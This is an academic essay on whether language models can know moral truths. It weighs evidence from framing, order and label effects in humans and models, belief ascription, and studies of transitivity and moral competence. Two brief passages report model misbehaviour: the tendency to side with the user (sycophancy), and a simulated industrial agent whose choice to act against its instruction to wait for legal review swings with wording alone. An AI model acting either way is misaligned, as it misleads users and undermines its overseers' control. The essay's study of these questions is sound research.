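Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2012), in *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?*, gave moral cases in different orders to professional philosophers and two comparison groups, and found order effects of similar size in all the groups. This is evidence against an objection that a critic of models might raise, that only careless moral judges are inconsistent. The order also affected how many philosophers accepted the doctrine of double effect, which holds that killing someone as a means to save others is worse than killing someone as a side effect of saving them. According to Demaree-Cotton's table, 62% accepted it in one order and 46% in the other.

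In *Philosophers’ Biased Judgments Persist Despite Training, Expertise and Reflection*, Schwitzgebel and Cushman then looked for conditions under which expertise would help. They recruited 497 people with graduate degrees in philosophy and 921 with graduate degrees in other fields. One case concerned a disease expected to kill 800 people. Participants chose between a programme that would save 200 for certain and a gamble with a one-in-four chance of saving everyone. Other participants read about the same programmes in terms of deaths. Across this case and a similar one about a nuclear accident, 79% of philosophers chose the gamble when the options described how many would die, compared with 32% when they described how many would be saved. Among non-philosophers, the figures were 83% and 43%.

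The researchers made half of the participants wait 15 seconds before each question and told them to consider other ways of describing the case, but this did not reduce the effects. The effects were also no smaller among philosophers who claimed expertise on these very issues or said they already had stable opinions. Of the professors who specialized in ethics, 26% gave two trolley cases the same rating when the case of diverting the trolley came first, and 56% did when it came second. However, the researchers did not replicate the earlier effect on philosophers' acceptance of the doctrine of double effect. *Intuitive Expertise in Moral Judgments*, a Daily Nous guest post by researchers in the field, reports that later work has confirmed the order effects on judgments about cases.

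The 47-point gap in the disaster cases is more than twice Demaree-Cotton's average, which leaves out experiments that, like these, ask only for a choice. Schwitzgebel and Cushman hold that this choice depends on a moral judgment, since lives are at stake. If they are right, at most 53% of verdicts in these cases are stable, close to Sinnott-Armstrong's 55%. A fair comparison can't count a model's forced choice between two programmes as a moral error and excuse a philosopher's as a mere preference.

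### The parity argument

The reply on behalf of models can now be stated as an argument:

1. People know some moral truths, even though presentation changes would reverse about a fifth of their verdicts on the cases that experimenters have studied.
2. So reversals at that rate do not by themselves rule out moral knowledge.
3. Some models reverse their verdicts no more often on comparable cases.
4. So reversals do not by themselves rule out moral knowledge in those models.

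The argument answers an objection but doesn't show that any model knows a moral truth. A model might still lack knowledge for some other reason, such as having no beliefs. The argument's advantage is that it needs no agreed limit on error, because people and models with the same error rate fall on the same side of any limit.

Testing the third premise requires measuring models and people in the same way. Suppose a model judges 100 cases under two presentations, and 15 verdicts change from "wrong" to "permissible" while 12 change the other way. Its flip rate is 27%, which looks worse than the 20% for people. But the share of "wrong" verdicts has changed by only three points, so the model would look 97% stable under Demaree-Cotton's subtraction. Studies that count every reversal by a model can therefore exaggerate the difference between models and people.

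The comparison is also mismatched because the human percentages describe many people judging one case, while a flip rate usually describes one model judging many cases. Demaree-Cotton points out that a figure of 20% could mean that each person is swayed a fifth of the time or that a fifth of people are swayed every time. The data she surveyed cannot distinguish the two. If the second is true, a model that flips 20% of its verdicts is less stable than most people.

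### Sensitivities that people do not share

Some changes in wording affect models' answers but not people's. When Vanessa Cheung and colleagues gave dilemmas to both, most of the models leaned towards "no" whichever action "no" stood for, and people did not. Someone swayed by the word "die" is at least responding to a description of what will happen to the victims. A preference for the word "no" has nothing to do with the case, so a critic can take it as a sign that the model isn't judging the case at all.

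Defenders of models could once have said that people's moral judgments are just as inconsistent. Experiments on priming seemed to show that people would make very different moral judgments if they were holding a hot coffee or sitting at a dirty desk. A post on The Experimental Philosophy Blog argues that we should no longer group framing effects with priming effects, because priming effects have turned out not to be real. If so, human judgment is less easily disturbed than it seemed, and comparing models to people is a weaker defense of models.

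A better answer is that reliability depends on how often a process goes wrong, whatever causes the errors. A false verdict caused by a label counts as much as one caused by the word "die". People can also be influenced by a case they have just judged, which explains most of the effects in Demaree-Cotton's table. A model that gets each case in a new conversation can't be influenced in this way.

This answers the objection about reliability but not the one about luck, which applies to any verdict that depends on the order of the options, however rare such verdicts are. Models' unfamiliar sensitivities also make the third premise harder to establish. Psychologists designed their framing tests to expose human weaknesses, so a model could match people on all of them and still reverse its verdict after a change that nobody would think to try on a person. Matching people on these tests is therefore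 weak evidence that a model is as consistent as people overall.

### Noticing and repairing a contradiction

A person who has contradicted herself can notice and change her mind. In *Fallible but improvable*, participants got a second chance to rate the same pairs of cases. They fully resolved 46% of their initial inconsistencies, narrowed another 17%, left 30% unchanged, and made the rest worse. They resolved more when they saw both cases together on one screen (52%) than when they saw them again on separate screens (38%). Showing them their earlier answers and asking whether these were consistent did not clearly help further. Some participants recognized a contradiction and kept it, while others removed one without having acknowledged it.

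A defender can reply that this ability is limited and that people seldom get to use it. Outside an experiment, hardly anyone reads the same dilemma in two wordings, and the philosophers who had to stop and reflect were no more consistent. A user can also show a model both versions of a case, or both of its answers, in one conversation. Experiments can test whether the model then repairs the contradiction, but they need careful design because models tend to side with the user, a tendency known as sycophancy. Suppose a model has called the same act "wrong" in one conversation and "permissible" in another. A tester could continue each conversation by presenting the opposite answer without hinting at which is better. The model has a stable view if it reaches the same verdict in both conversations, but if it switches sides both times, it has only deferred to the latest message.

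Repair also makes judgments more consistent without necessarily making them more accurate. Seeing cases side by side can change the verdict. Sager, in *Moral preference reversals*, reports six studies of dilemmas in which someone kills one person to save others. People rated killing one person directly to save many as worse than killing one indirectly to save a few when they judged the acts separately, but the ranking reversed when they judged them together. The wish to be consistent may also produce some order effects. Schwitzgebel and Cushman found that people who have just judged the footbridge case tend to judge diverting the trolley the same way, so their verdict on diverting the trolley depends on which case came first.

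Even so, people gain an advantage when they correct their inconsistencies. Their method of judging may include checking one verdict against another, and in *Fallible but improvable* the average inconsistency score fell from 5.16 to 3.16 out of 25 on the second attempt. A model that answers at once should be compared with people's first reactions. To test whether a model knows moral truths as well as a thoughtful person does, researchers should compare its verdicts with those people give after a chance to reconsider, and should give the model the same chance.

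### One flaw in millions of conversations

Millions of people may consult the same model, so a single flaw can mislead many of them in the same way. Human advisers make different mistakes, which partly cancel out. If five advisers each have an independent 20% chance of being wrong about a yes-or-no question, the majority is wrong only about 6% of the time. If five people all consult one model that makes the same mistake in every conversation, comparing their answers won't reveal it.

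But human errors are not independent either. The word "die" pushed philosophers and non-philosophers in the same direction, so a newspaper that describes a policy in terms of deaths could move most of its readers together. More importantly, the number of people who hear an answer seems irrelevant to whether the adviser knows it. An advice columnist with a million readers does not know less about a reader's dilemma than a neighbour with the same evidence and judgment.

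The scale of a model's use matters if the reliability required for knowledge depends on the stakes. A reviewer suggested to Demaree-Cotton that important beliefs, including moral ones, may need to meet a higher standard of reliability than everyday perceptual beliefs. On that view, 80% reliability might be too low for a moral belief, and a widely used model might need to be more reliable than one person talking to a friend. A model could then have the same error rate as a person but lack knowledge that the person has, so the parity argument would fail for models whose advice carries higher stakes. Those who think knowledge doesn't depend on stakes can still accept a higher standard for deploying a model, just as a hospital can require a second nurse to check a dose that the first already knows is correct.

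### How much error is too much

Neither side of the debate about human moral intuitions gives an exact limit on how much unreliability is acceptable. Sinnott-Armstrong declines to set one, and Demaree-Cotton argues that he therefore has to explain why 20% would be too much. Andow thinks that moral philosophy would be in trouble even if intuitions were right 51% of the time. He also finds the influence of a single frame surprisingly large, given that framing is probably only one of many irrelevant influences.

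The limit also depends on which verdicts are grouped together. An average of 80% combines verdicts that rarely change with others that reverse 40% of the time. In Demaree-Cotton's survey, order changed people's verdicts on diverting the trolley but had no significant effect on their verdicts about the footbridge. She expects framing to matter less for everyday moral questions on which people have strong opinions, because research outside ethics has found weaker framing effects on strongly held attitudes. If she is right, the 20% measures how unstable people's verdicts on dilemmas are and is little evidence of whether they know that torture is wrong.

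### Accepting that nobody knows

Defenders of the parity argument can stay consistent by accepting that perhaps neither people nor models know the answer in cases where a trivial change would often have reversed their verdict. This scepticism would leave most human moral knowledge intact if those cases are mostly dilemmas. Someone can admit that she does not know whether to divert the trolley and still claim to know that robbing a stranger at gunpoint is wrong. Many people would probably say this without having heard of framing effects.

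This option requires some way of telling which cases are affected. People's own confidence is a partial guide. Andow discusses experiments by Wright in which the strength of people's intuitions predicted well whether a case belonged to the stable group, though he notes that framing can still affect strong intuitions. A model's probabilities might serve the same purpose if verdicts with high probabilities tended to stay the same when the question was reworded, but that would have to be tested.

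Accepting this limited scepticism also narrows what the parity argument can establish. Its first premise combines the claim that people know some moral truths with a reversal rate measured mostly on dilemmas. If people have no knowledge in the dilemmas they reverse on, their instability there doesn't show that a model can be unstable on clear cases and still know the answers. A model that changes its verdict on the trolley problem as often as people do is no worse off than they are, but the comparison is no defence of a model that changes its verdict on armed robbery a fifth of the time unless people do the same.

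## The view that models have no settled moral beliefs

The parity argument compares how often people and models reverse their moral beliefs, so it assumes that models have some. Suppose a model calls it wrong for the employee to read his colleague's private messages, then calls the same act permissible when a user rewords the question. The earlier arguments treated such a reversal as evidence that the model's belief is unreliable, but the model may have no belief about the act at all. Knowledge requires belief on the usual analysis, so the model would then lack knowledge regardless of reliability or luck.

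On this view, someone who believes that an act was wrong generally treats it as wrong whenever the question comes up, unless she forgets or changes her mind. If a model answers "wrong" only when "wrong" is option B, we can predict all its answers from the labels, and saying that the model believes the act was wrong adds nothing. The argument applies to each case separately, so a model might have no belief about the private messages and still believe that armed robbery is wrong.

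Other critics deny that models have beliefs, however consistent their verdicts are. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (Freire, Nahon and colleagues, 2026) reviews this debate. It cites Goddu and colleagues, who hold that current models generate language without grasping meaning or truth and have no genuine beliefs. Yildirim and Paul take a milder view and credit models with "instrumental knowledge", meaning statistical connections that support useful predictions. If Goddu and colleagues are right, even a perfectly consistent model would have no moral knowledge, whereas the argument from inconsistency leaves open that such a model might have some.

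### Standards for ascribing a belief

The philosopher Daniel Dennett proposed that we may treat a system as having beliefs when this helps us predict its behaviour well. As Freire and colleagues explain, we can often predict a chess program's next move more easily by saying that it "believes" its bishop is threatened than by describing its circuits. Dennett called this the intentional stance, and we can take it without holding any view about what the program is really like. By this standard, saying that a model believes reading the messages was wrong should help us predict how it will answer a paraphrase and whether it would advise another employee to read them. If the model's verdict depends on the order of the options, we can't predict even its next answer by attributing that belief to it.

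Another standard concerns the model's internal states. Li and colleagues trained a model only to predict legal moves in the board game Othello and found that it had developed an internal representation of the board. When they altered that representation, the model's behaviour changed. A moral counterpart would be an internal state that tracks whether an act is wrong and helps to determine the verdict. The state's effect on the verdict matters because, as Freire and colleagues point out, researchers may be able to extract information from a model's internal states that the model does not properly use. A model could represent wrongness consistently while its verdicts changed with the wording of the question. Whether that representation would be a belief depends on whether beliefs have to guide what the believer says.

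A third standard is coherence. The philosopher Crispin Sartwell argued that no one can hold a belief in isolation. For example, a person can't believe a mathematical conjecture without believing other things about numbers. Sartwell defined knowledge as true belief, without requiring justification, and relied on this demanding idea of belief to exclude lucky guesses.

### Which definitions of knowledge require consistency

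Fierro, Dhar and colleagues (2024), in *Defining Knowledge*, turn Sartwell's account and four others into conditions that researchers could test on a language model. In simplified form, a model knows that p under each account if:

- true belief (Sartwell): p is true, the model is confident of p and of everything that follows from p, and it believes nothing that implies that p is false;
- justified true belief (which they take from Nozick): p is true, the model is confident of p, and someone can trace its answer to a justification, such as sound reasoning or a training text that states p;
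- knowledge as a basic state (Williamson): p is in the model's "knowledge bank";
- intellectual virtue (Linda Zagzebski): p is true, and the model believes it only because of a process that aims at truth;
- correct prediction (J. L. Austin): the model probably meets Sartwell's conditions for p and for the relevant propositions that follow from it.

Only the first and last accounts explicitly require a model's answers to be coherent, and the last is less strict because it excludes irrelevant consequences and allows some failures.

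The researchers illustrate the difference with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model from Meta. It answered that platypuses are mammals and have fur, but also that mammals do not lay eggs and that platypuses do. The last two answers imply that platypuses are not mammals, so the model fails the true-belief test. It passes the justification test because it gave correct reasons for classing platypuses as mammals when the researchers asked for a step-by-step explanation. It also passes the prediction test, since it is usually true that mammals don't lay eggs. So whether the model knows that platypuses are mammals depends on the definition of knowledge.

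Many people would give the same four answers, because they hear "mammals do not lay eggs" as a generalization that allows exceptions. Moral principles often work the same way. Someone who says that lying is wrong and then approves of a lie that saves a life has contradicted herself only if she meant that lying is always wrong. Researchers testing a model's moral coherence therefore have to establish whether its stated principle allows exceptions before they count a contradiction.

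The true-belief account also rules out too much knowledge if we always combine separate answers into a single belief, as the platypus example does. A model that believes both that reading the messages was wrong and that it was not wrong would then also believe the two claims together. In classical logic, a contradiction implies every proposition, including the denial of everything else the model believes, so this one contradiction would stop the model from knowing that Paris is the capital of France. Almost everyone has contradictory beliefs about something, so people would know hardly anything either.

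The most common test of factual knowledge in models is very lenient. A model counts as knowing a fact if it completes a single sentence correctly. It can pass by naming Berlin as the capital of Germany under one wording, even if it names Hamburg under another. If the same test were applied to morality, a model would count as knowing that an act is wrong even if it had said so by chance.

Austin's account falls between the two extremes. Researchers could test whether a model knows that a certain armed robbery was wrong by asking about it in many wordings, then asking about what follows, such as whether the robber owes the victim her money back. The model would pass if it answered well most of the time. But the account doesn't specify how often "most of the time" is, so it would not settle whether a model that reverses a tenth of its verdicts would pass.

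Fierro and colleagues also surveyed 105 people, about half of them philosophers and 36% computer scientists. Among the philosophers, 54% said that language models do not currently know anything and 11% said that they do. The computer scientists were split, with 31% saying no and 34% yes. In both groups, more people thought that models could have knowledge in theory (24% of philosophers and 55% of computer scientists). Philosophers most often accepted the definition of knowledge based on intellectual virtue (62%), and 60% of them rejected the one based on prediction.

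These answers are little evidence of whether experts think knowledge requires consistency. To keep the survey short, the researchers left out the requirement that a knower also believe what follows from what she knows. They suggest that some philosophers may have rejected the true-belief definition because it lacked this requirement. The word "useful" in the prediction question may also have put people off. The survey questions were also about knowledge in general, so someone who said models know facts about geography might not think they know anything about right and wrong.

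### Steady answers from memory

A model that always gives the same verdict may just be repeating what it has read. It is hard to tell whether a model is reasoning about a moral question or reproducing patterns from its training text. Haas, Bridgers, Manzini and their co-authors, some of them at Google DeepMind, call this the facsimile problem in a 2026 paper in *Nature*. Training text contains the trolley problem and decades of commentary on it, so a model's steady answer to it is weak evidence of a belief. Haas and colleagues want tests of moral competence, which means giving good moral answers because of the considerations that make them good.

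Another difficulty, which the paper calls moral multidimensionality, is that a verdict can depend on many considerations at once, and some details that look important are not. The UAB Reporter (2026), published by the University of Alabama at Birmingham, where the philosopher and co-author Joshua May works, gives the example of lying to one's spouse. This is usually wrong, but not when the lie keeps a birthday party secret, and it doesn't matter whether the lie is told on a Monday or a Tuesday. The paper proposes varying both relevant and irrelevant details in each test question. A model that changes its verdict for the party but not for the day gives better evidence of a moral belief than one whose verdict never changes.

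The third difficulty is moral pluralism. Moral standards differ between cultures and between fields such as medicine and business, so a model with users worldwide may need to recognize several of them. Freire and colleagues instead describe the problem as models' ability to answer from incompatible moral perspectives without having a stable one of their own. In either case, opposite verdicts need not be mistakes if two users asked about different traditions. But this doesn't justify a reversal caused by the order of the options, because the order doesn't change which tradition the question is about.

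Haas and colleagues call for both adversarial and confirmatory tests. According to *Measuring AI Accountability Through Argumentation Analysis* (2026), the adversarial tests are meant to be disconfirming, so they are designed to reveal signs that a model is only matching surface patterns. They require cases the model has not already read. The UAB Reporter says one of the paper's examples involves artificial insemination and a father who becomes his own half-brother. A model that reacted only to the family terms might condemn the arrangement as incest without checking whether the usual reasons against incest apply. May does not think current systems have moral competence, though he says future ones might.

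### Whether models rank moral values

One way to look for structure behind a model's verdicts is to ask it which of two wrongs is worse. If a model rates A worse than B, B worse than C, and C worse than A, no ranking fits its answers. A set of judgments without such cycles is transitive. In *Do large language models rank moral values?*, Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026) tested five models for transitivity: GPT-5.2, Gemini 2.5 Flash, DeepSeek V3.2, Grok 4.1 Fast and Llama 4 Maverick.

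Their cases were one-sentence descriptions of acts that violate one of seven moral values, including fairness, loyalty and care for people's physical well-being. Seven values make 21 pairs. The researchers gave each pair to every model at six levels of severity and in two orders, which produced 60 sets of 21 judgments. They asked which act was morally worse and recorded the probabilities each model assigned to "1" and "2", without sampling an answer.

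Because these judgments are probabilities, the researchers needed a definition of transitivity that allows for some variation. Let P(x,y) be the probability that the model picks x as worse than y. The weakest test requires a single ranking such that, in every pair, the model picks the higher-ranked wrong with a probability of at least 0.5. A stricter test raises this to 0.9. The third test allows the model to have several rankings and to draw one of them at random for each judgment. If x is above y with probability P(x,y), and y is above z with probability P(y,z), then both hold together with a probability of at least P(x,y) + P(y,z) − 1. Whenever both hold, x is above z. So the probabilities must satisfy

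P(x,y) + P(y,z) − P(x,z) ≤ 1,

along with further conditions when there are more than five options. Probabilities of 1, 1 and 0.5 pass the weakest test but fail this one, because if x is always above y and y is always above z, x can't be above z only half the time. This third test suits Haas and colleagues' suggestion that a widely used model should accommodate several sets of moral commitments in parallel.

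Of the 60 sets, 36 passed the weakest test, 8 passed the strict one and 13 passed the test for several rankings. GPT-5.2 did best, passing the weakest test in 10 of its 12 sets and the strict one in 6. DeepSeek passed the weakest test in 9 sets but never passed the strict one. If a coin toss had decided which wrong the model favoured in each pair, only about 0.24% of the sets (7!/2²¹) would have passed the weakest test. The actual pass rate of 60% is far above that, so something was ordering the models' choices, though Wasson and colleagues call the orderings weak or unstable.

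Something other than moral beliefs may have produced the models' rankings. When the researchers reversed the order of the two acts in each pair, the ranking or the pattern of violations changed in 26 of 30 comparisons. Some of these changes may have been small, since swapping two neighbouring values counts as a different ranking, but others were drastic. In one of Grok's sets, physical harm went from the worst wrong to the second-least bad, and most of the ranking reversed. A bias towards one position could cause this. If the pairs followed a fixed list of values, a model that always picked the first act would produce a perfectly transitive ranking without considering the acts, and reversing the order would reverse the ranking.

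When Wasson and colleagues averaged each model's probabilities over severity levels and orders, four of the five models passed both the weakest test and the test for several rankings. All four ranked physical harm first and disloyalty last, as most people do. But for GPT-5.2, DeepSeek and Grok, the averaged ranking matched none of the rankings from individual sets. The researchers conclude that averaging created the appearance of a moral hierarchy.

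Their evidence does not quite establish this. Averaging over the two orders of the same pair cancels a bias towards one position, so it could also reveal a real tendency that the bias had hidden. Averaging over severity levels is more questionable because it combines different acts. The study averaged over both at once, so its result can't separate the two effects. The comparison with people has a similar weakness. Earlier research found transitive moral judgments in people, but researchers have to estimate a person's choice probabilities from repeated trials, while they can read a model's probabilities from a single prompt.

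A coherent ranking that survived reordering would be evidence of moral belief, though not proof. As Wasson and colleagues point out, a process with no moral content can also produce transitive choices. A model that always picked the longer sentence would do so. A model without a coherent ranking could still have moral beliefs. All the acts in the study violated some moral value, and a person can be sure that two acts are wrong without knowing which is worse. If she has to choose between them, her choice may be arbitrary. The results therefore count against the idea that these models weigh moral values in a settled way, but they are much weaker evidence about whether the models believe that assault is wrong. The researchers also turned off the models' reasoning modes, and leaving them on might have made the choices more orderly.

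### Principles, professed values and actions

Contradictions between principles would be more direct evidence against belief. *Incoherent by Design?* tested three fairly small open models on four moral scenarios and reports contradiction rates as high as 78%. For each scenario and each of three ethical theories, it used three questions meant to evoke the theory without naming it. AI agents and human annotators translated the answers into formal logic and compared them in pairs.

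The 78% comes from one scenario under duty-based ethics, where 7 of 9 pairs of answers conflicted. Across all four scenarios, 9 of 36 pairs conflicted under duty-based ethics and 7 of 36 under utilitarianism. In the scenario with the highest rate, a woman with late-stage dementia keeps asking for her husband, who died five years ago, and her child tells her that he is at the grocery store. One question is whether this lie is morally correct. Another is about telling her the truth, which is a different act, so opposite answers to the two questions need not conflict.

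The two answers in the paper's worked example are compatible. In one, Llama-3.1-8B wrote that the morality of the choice depends on motives and consequences. In the other, it wrote that the answer depends on weighing honesty against harm and considering the long-term effects. A thoughtful person might mention both in the same conversation, but the study counts them as a conflict because the two conditions differ in meaning. If many of the other conflicts are like this one, the 78% figure is weak evidence that the models contradict their own principles.

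A model's stated values can also fail to predict its later judgments, as earlier research cited by Wasson and colleagues found. People are often hypocrites too, but a person who professes honesty and then lies usually has something to gain, which explains how she can lie while still believing in honesty. A model gains nothing by endorsing loyalty on a questionnaire and ignoring it in a short story. A simpler explanation is that the questionnaire and the story prompted different text, and neither response reflected a belief about loyalty.

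A system's beliefs should also show in what it does. Libert, Prinzhorn and Henselmans (2026), in *Moral Competence Before Moral Content*, put nine models in charge of simulated tasks. In one, an agent that monitors an industrial site detects a chemical leak. Its instructions are to wait for legal review, but waiting may allow a harmful spill. The researchers described the situation in five wordings and increased the potential harm in five steps, running each combination 100 times. Rewording should not change how often the agent intervenes. As the harm increases, the agent may switch from waiting to intervening, but it should not switch back.

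No model met the researchers' standards in all three scenarios. In the most extreme case, rewording a scenario without changing the stakes shifted how often a model took the action by 99 percentage points. But the researchers designed the scenarios to make both courses of action defensible, so a model could switch between them without contradicting any belief about what is permissible. Even so, whatever moral beliefs that model had did not determine what it did.

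### Conflicting beliefs

People can have conflicting beliefs without ceasing to believe anything. A driver may know that a bridge closes on Sundays and plan her own errands around the closure, yet absent-mindedly tell a visitor to cross it on Sunday. She knows about the closure but recalls it only in some situations.

Something similar could be true of a model. Suppose it condemns reading the messages whenever the prompt mentions privacy but permits it whenever the prompt emphasizes the theft, regardless of how the prompt is paraphrased or how the options are ordered. We could reasonably say that the model has two conflicting beliefs, each triggered by particular information. That description does not fit a model that picks whichever option is labelled B, since the label carries no information about the case.

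Even if a model has moral beliefs in this sense, it may still lack moral knowledge. If it sometimes believes that the act was wrong and sometimes that it was not, one of those beliefs is false, and the arguments from reliability and luck apply again. But most people would say that the driver knows the bridge closes on Sundays despite her bad advice, because she gets it right whenever she plans a trip. If they are right, a model might also know something that it reliably gets right within a certain range of prompts, even if it gets it wrong outside that range.

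### Beliefs that come in degrees

Beliefs can also be stronger or weaker. A model that gives "wrong" a probability of 0.6 under every wording will often contradict itself on repeated runs, but those contradictions could reflect a stable, uncertain belief.

Framing effects are harder to explain this way. One model might give "wrong" a probability of 0.5 under every wording, while another gives it 0.95 under half of them and 0.05 under the rest. Both would answer "wrong" half the time overall, but only the first could have a single degree of belief. Even for the first model, the probability of a word is not automatically a degree of belief. Fierro and colleagues count a model as believing something only if it is more confident of it than of the alternatives, because models can give fairly high probabilities to any grammatical sentence.

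Degrees of belief must also be coherent. If an act is either wrong or permissible, but not both, a model's confidence in the two verdicts should add up to 1. Researchers could ask "Was it wrong?" and "Was it permissible?" in separate conversations. If the probability of "yes" is 0.7 for the first question and 0.6 for the second, the total is 1.3, and no single degree of belief fits both answers. A preference for the word "yes" could cause this mismatch.

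A coherent degree of belief may still be too weak for knowledge. If a model gives "wrong" a probability of 0.55 under every wording and the act was wrong, it favors the correct answer, but we would hardly say that a person who was only that confident knew it. The case for knowledge is stronger when the probability stays close to 1, but then the verdict seldom changes, so there is little inconsistency to cast doubt on the belief.

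## The view that the way of asking hides what models know

A model's answer can misreport its judgment. Suppose the model's computation favours "wrong" for the employee who read his colleague's messages, but the model must answer with a single letter and tends to choose "A". If option A is "permissible", the model may answer "A". On this view, many reversals are failures to report a judgment, and they are weak evidence about whether the judgment is sound.

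### Competence and performance

The linguist Noam Chomsky distinguished competence, what someone knows, from performance, what they do with it on a particular occasion. Firestone (2020), in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, illustrates the difference with slips of the tongue. A native speaker who says "I swimmed yesterday" still knows the past tense of "swim", whereas an English speaker who can't follow a sentence in Mandarin lacks the knowledge to do so.

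Psychologists distinguish a missing ability from a hidden one by removing the obstacle that might be hiding it and testing again. Babies drop their toys as if they didn't know that things fall, but they also have poor control of their hands. When researchers showed them objects that seemed to float, the babies stared longer than they did at supported ones, which suggests that they expected the objects to fall. The same method can confirm that an ability is missing. Chimpanzees may lack the vocal tract for English, so researchers taught one, Nim Chimpsky, sign language. He learned some words and short phrases but never mastered the grammar.

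In *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation*, Millière and Rathkopf (2024) adapt the distinction to language models. They define competence as a system's computational capacity to meet a standard of success under ideal conditions. Researchers readily accept that a model can pass a test without the relevant competence, for instance by memorizing the answers. Millière and Rathkopf complain that researchers seldom consider that a model can also have the competence and fail the test.

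In one example, Hu and Frank asked models which of two sentences was better English, "Every child has studied" or "Every child have studied", and told them to respond with 1 or 2. They also compared the probabilities that the models gave to the two sentences, without asking the question. Comparing probabilities often gave better results. Wasson and colleagues' test of moral rankings resembled the first method, since their prompt told models to respond with only the number of the morally worse situation.

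The second method is harder to apply to morality than to grammar. Ungrammatical sentences are rare in the text a model learns from, so a sentence's probability is a reasonable sign of whether the model tracks grammar. But the probability of "What he did was wrong" depends partly on how often people write such things, which is a poor guide to whether they are true.

Unequal test conditions can also hide an ability. Lakretz and colleagues found that people did better than models at matching verbs to subjects in sentences with several nested clauses. But only the people had received instructions, training and feedback. When Lampinen put a few worked examples in the prompt, the models did as well as people or better.

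Competence in this sense is weaker than knowledge of a particular answer. A student who can multiply is able to work out 17 × 19, but she may not know the product until she does. Similarly, a model might be able to reach the right verdict on the private messages under ideal conditions without having reached it yet.

### How a label can reverse a verdict

The best-understood obstacle is the letter that labels each answer option. Zheng, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Are Not Robust Multiple Choice Selectors*, gave 20 models multiple-choice questions about school subjects, science and common sense. In one check, on 1,000 questions whose correct answers were spread equally over A, B, C and D, Llama-30B chose A 34.6% of the time and D only 15.8%. On the full set of questions, its accuracy was 68.2% when the correct answer was always A and 41.2% when it was always D.

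These models are old, but the experiment separated a preference for the letter A from a preference for whichever option comes first, which are easy to confuse. The researchers measured how much GPT-3.5's accuracy varied with the letter of the correct answer. The variation was 5.5 points in the usual format and 5.1 when they shuffled the letters so that A could stand beside any option. It fell to 1.0 when they removed the letters and had the model write out its chosen option. Most of GPT-3.5's bias therefore came from the letters, though some other models kept a good deal of bias without them.

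Zheng and colleagues describe the bias with a simple formula. The probability that a model answers with a given letter is proportional to

(its prior preference for that letter) × (its preference for the option beside that letter).

They call the second factor the model's "true belief" about the option, though the formula doesn't show that it is a belief in the philosophical sense.

Suppose a model's preference for the letter A doubles the odds of whichever option is labeled A. At temperature 1, this is equivalent to adding a fixed amount, about 0.69, to the score from which the model computes the probability of "A". The table uses invented numbers to show how this affects the probability that the model calls an act wrong.

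| Invented case | Content alone | "Wrong" is option A | "Wrong" is option B |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Weak preference | 0.60 | 0.75 | 0.43 |
| Strong preference | 0.95 | 0.97 | 0.90 |

In the first case, the odds of "wrong" are 3 to 2 on content alone. The bonus makes them 3 to 1 when "wrong" is option A and 3 to 4 when it is option B, so the more likely verdict changes. In the second case, the odds start at 19 to 1, too high for the same bonus to reverse. With a bonus of this size, swapping the labels reverses a verdict only if its probability on content alone is between one-third and two-thirds.

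A small label bias can explain reversals in close calls, but a probability of 0.6 for "wrong" based on content alone is only a weak preference. To reverse a preference of 0.95, the bias would have to multiply the odds of the other answer by more than 19. Anyone who claims that a reversal conceals a firm judgment therefore needs evidence of a very strong bias.

In both invented cases, the odds of "wrong" are four times as high when "wrong" is option A as when it is option B. If a fixed bonus causes the reversals, researchers should find the same ratio on other questions, including ones unrelated to morality. Zheng and colleagues estimated each model's bias from a small share of the questions, such as 5%, and used it to correct the answers to the rest. The estimates also transferred well between subject areas, which suggests that the bias is a fairly general feature of a model.

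Letting a model reason first may weaken the bias. Zheng and colleagues found that it made little difference to GPT-3.5, but *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models* (2026) reports that adding "Let's think step by step" significantly reduced the bias in almost all the models it tested. Millière and Rathkopf compare a model that must answer at once to a student who has to do a problem in her head but would succeed with pen and paper. But the model may form its judgment while it reasons, in which case a quick answer doesn't hide a judgment the model had already formed.

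The defence works better for labels than for other presentation changes. Millière and Rathkopf treat a demand as separate from the ability under test if it lowers performance and is conceptually independent of that ability. Picking the right letter meets both conditions, because nobody needs to handle multiple-choice labels to tell right from wrong. But a model that doesn't recognize that "read the messages" and "looked through the messages" describe the same act has trouble understanding the case, and understanding the case is part of judging it.

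### The unconfident examinee

In 1966 the philosopher Colin Radford described a man named Jean who is sure that he knows no English history. When someone asks him for dates, Jean thinks he is guessing, but he gets many of them right, including the year of Queen Elizabeth's death, 1603. Radford concluded that Jean knew the date without believing it.

In *Knowing That P Without Believing That P*, Myers-Schulz and Schwitzgebel (2011) tested people's reactions to a similar case. Kate studied hard for an exam and recited the date to a friend a few hours before it. When the teacher announces that one minute is left, she panics, can't recall the date and writes "1603" as a guess. Of the 30 people asked whether Kate knew the date, 87% said yes, compared with 37% of another 30 asked whether she believed it.

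If Radford is right, a model could have moral knowledge without moral beliefs, so the argument that models have no settled beliefs would not rule out moral knowledge. Many philosophers resist his conclusion. David Armstrong replied that the case is too unclear to test a theory of knowledge. Rose and Schaffer (2012), in *Knowledge Entails Dispositional Belief*, accept that Kate knows but argue that she also believes. They count information as believed if it is available to the mind, even when the person isn't thinking of it. Most people believe in this sense that 7 + 5 = 12 even when they are asleep. On their view, Kate's panic masks her belief, just as careful packing keeps a fragile glass from breaking when it is struck. When Rose and Schaffer repeated the surveys with questions about this kind of belief, people's answers fitted the view that knowledge requires belief.

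Both accounts of Kate help the defender of models, since both allow someone to know an answer that she can't give confidently. But Rose and Schaffer can say that Kate's belief is masked because she stored the date when she studied, and her memory presumably guided her guess. If she had panicked and written "1613", only her history of studying would suggest that she knew the date. A model that reverses its verdict has also given the wrong answer on one of the two occasions. A defender therefore needs other evidence that the model had stored the right answer, and a general history of reading about ethics is weaker evidence than Kate's having recited that very date.

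### Judging models by their reasons

The reasons a model gives might provide such evidence. Suppose a model's reasons always include that the colleague had not consented and that the employee could have reported his suspicion, but its final answer letter changes with the order of the options. The reasons might then express the model's judgment, and the letter might be a bad summary of them.

In *Beyond Verdicts*, Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar give a different argument for paying more attention to reasons. They surveyed 69 papers that tested the moral competence of language models. All but one looked at verdicts, and 75% compared them with a reference answer, but only 39% assessed the quality of the models' reasoning. Snoswell and colleagues think there is often no single correct verdict to compare with, because reasonable people disagree about many moral questions. They would rather ask whether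 a model's verdicts fall within a reasonable range and whether it can justify them.

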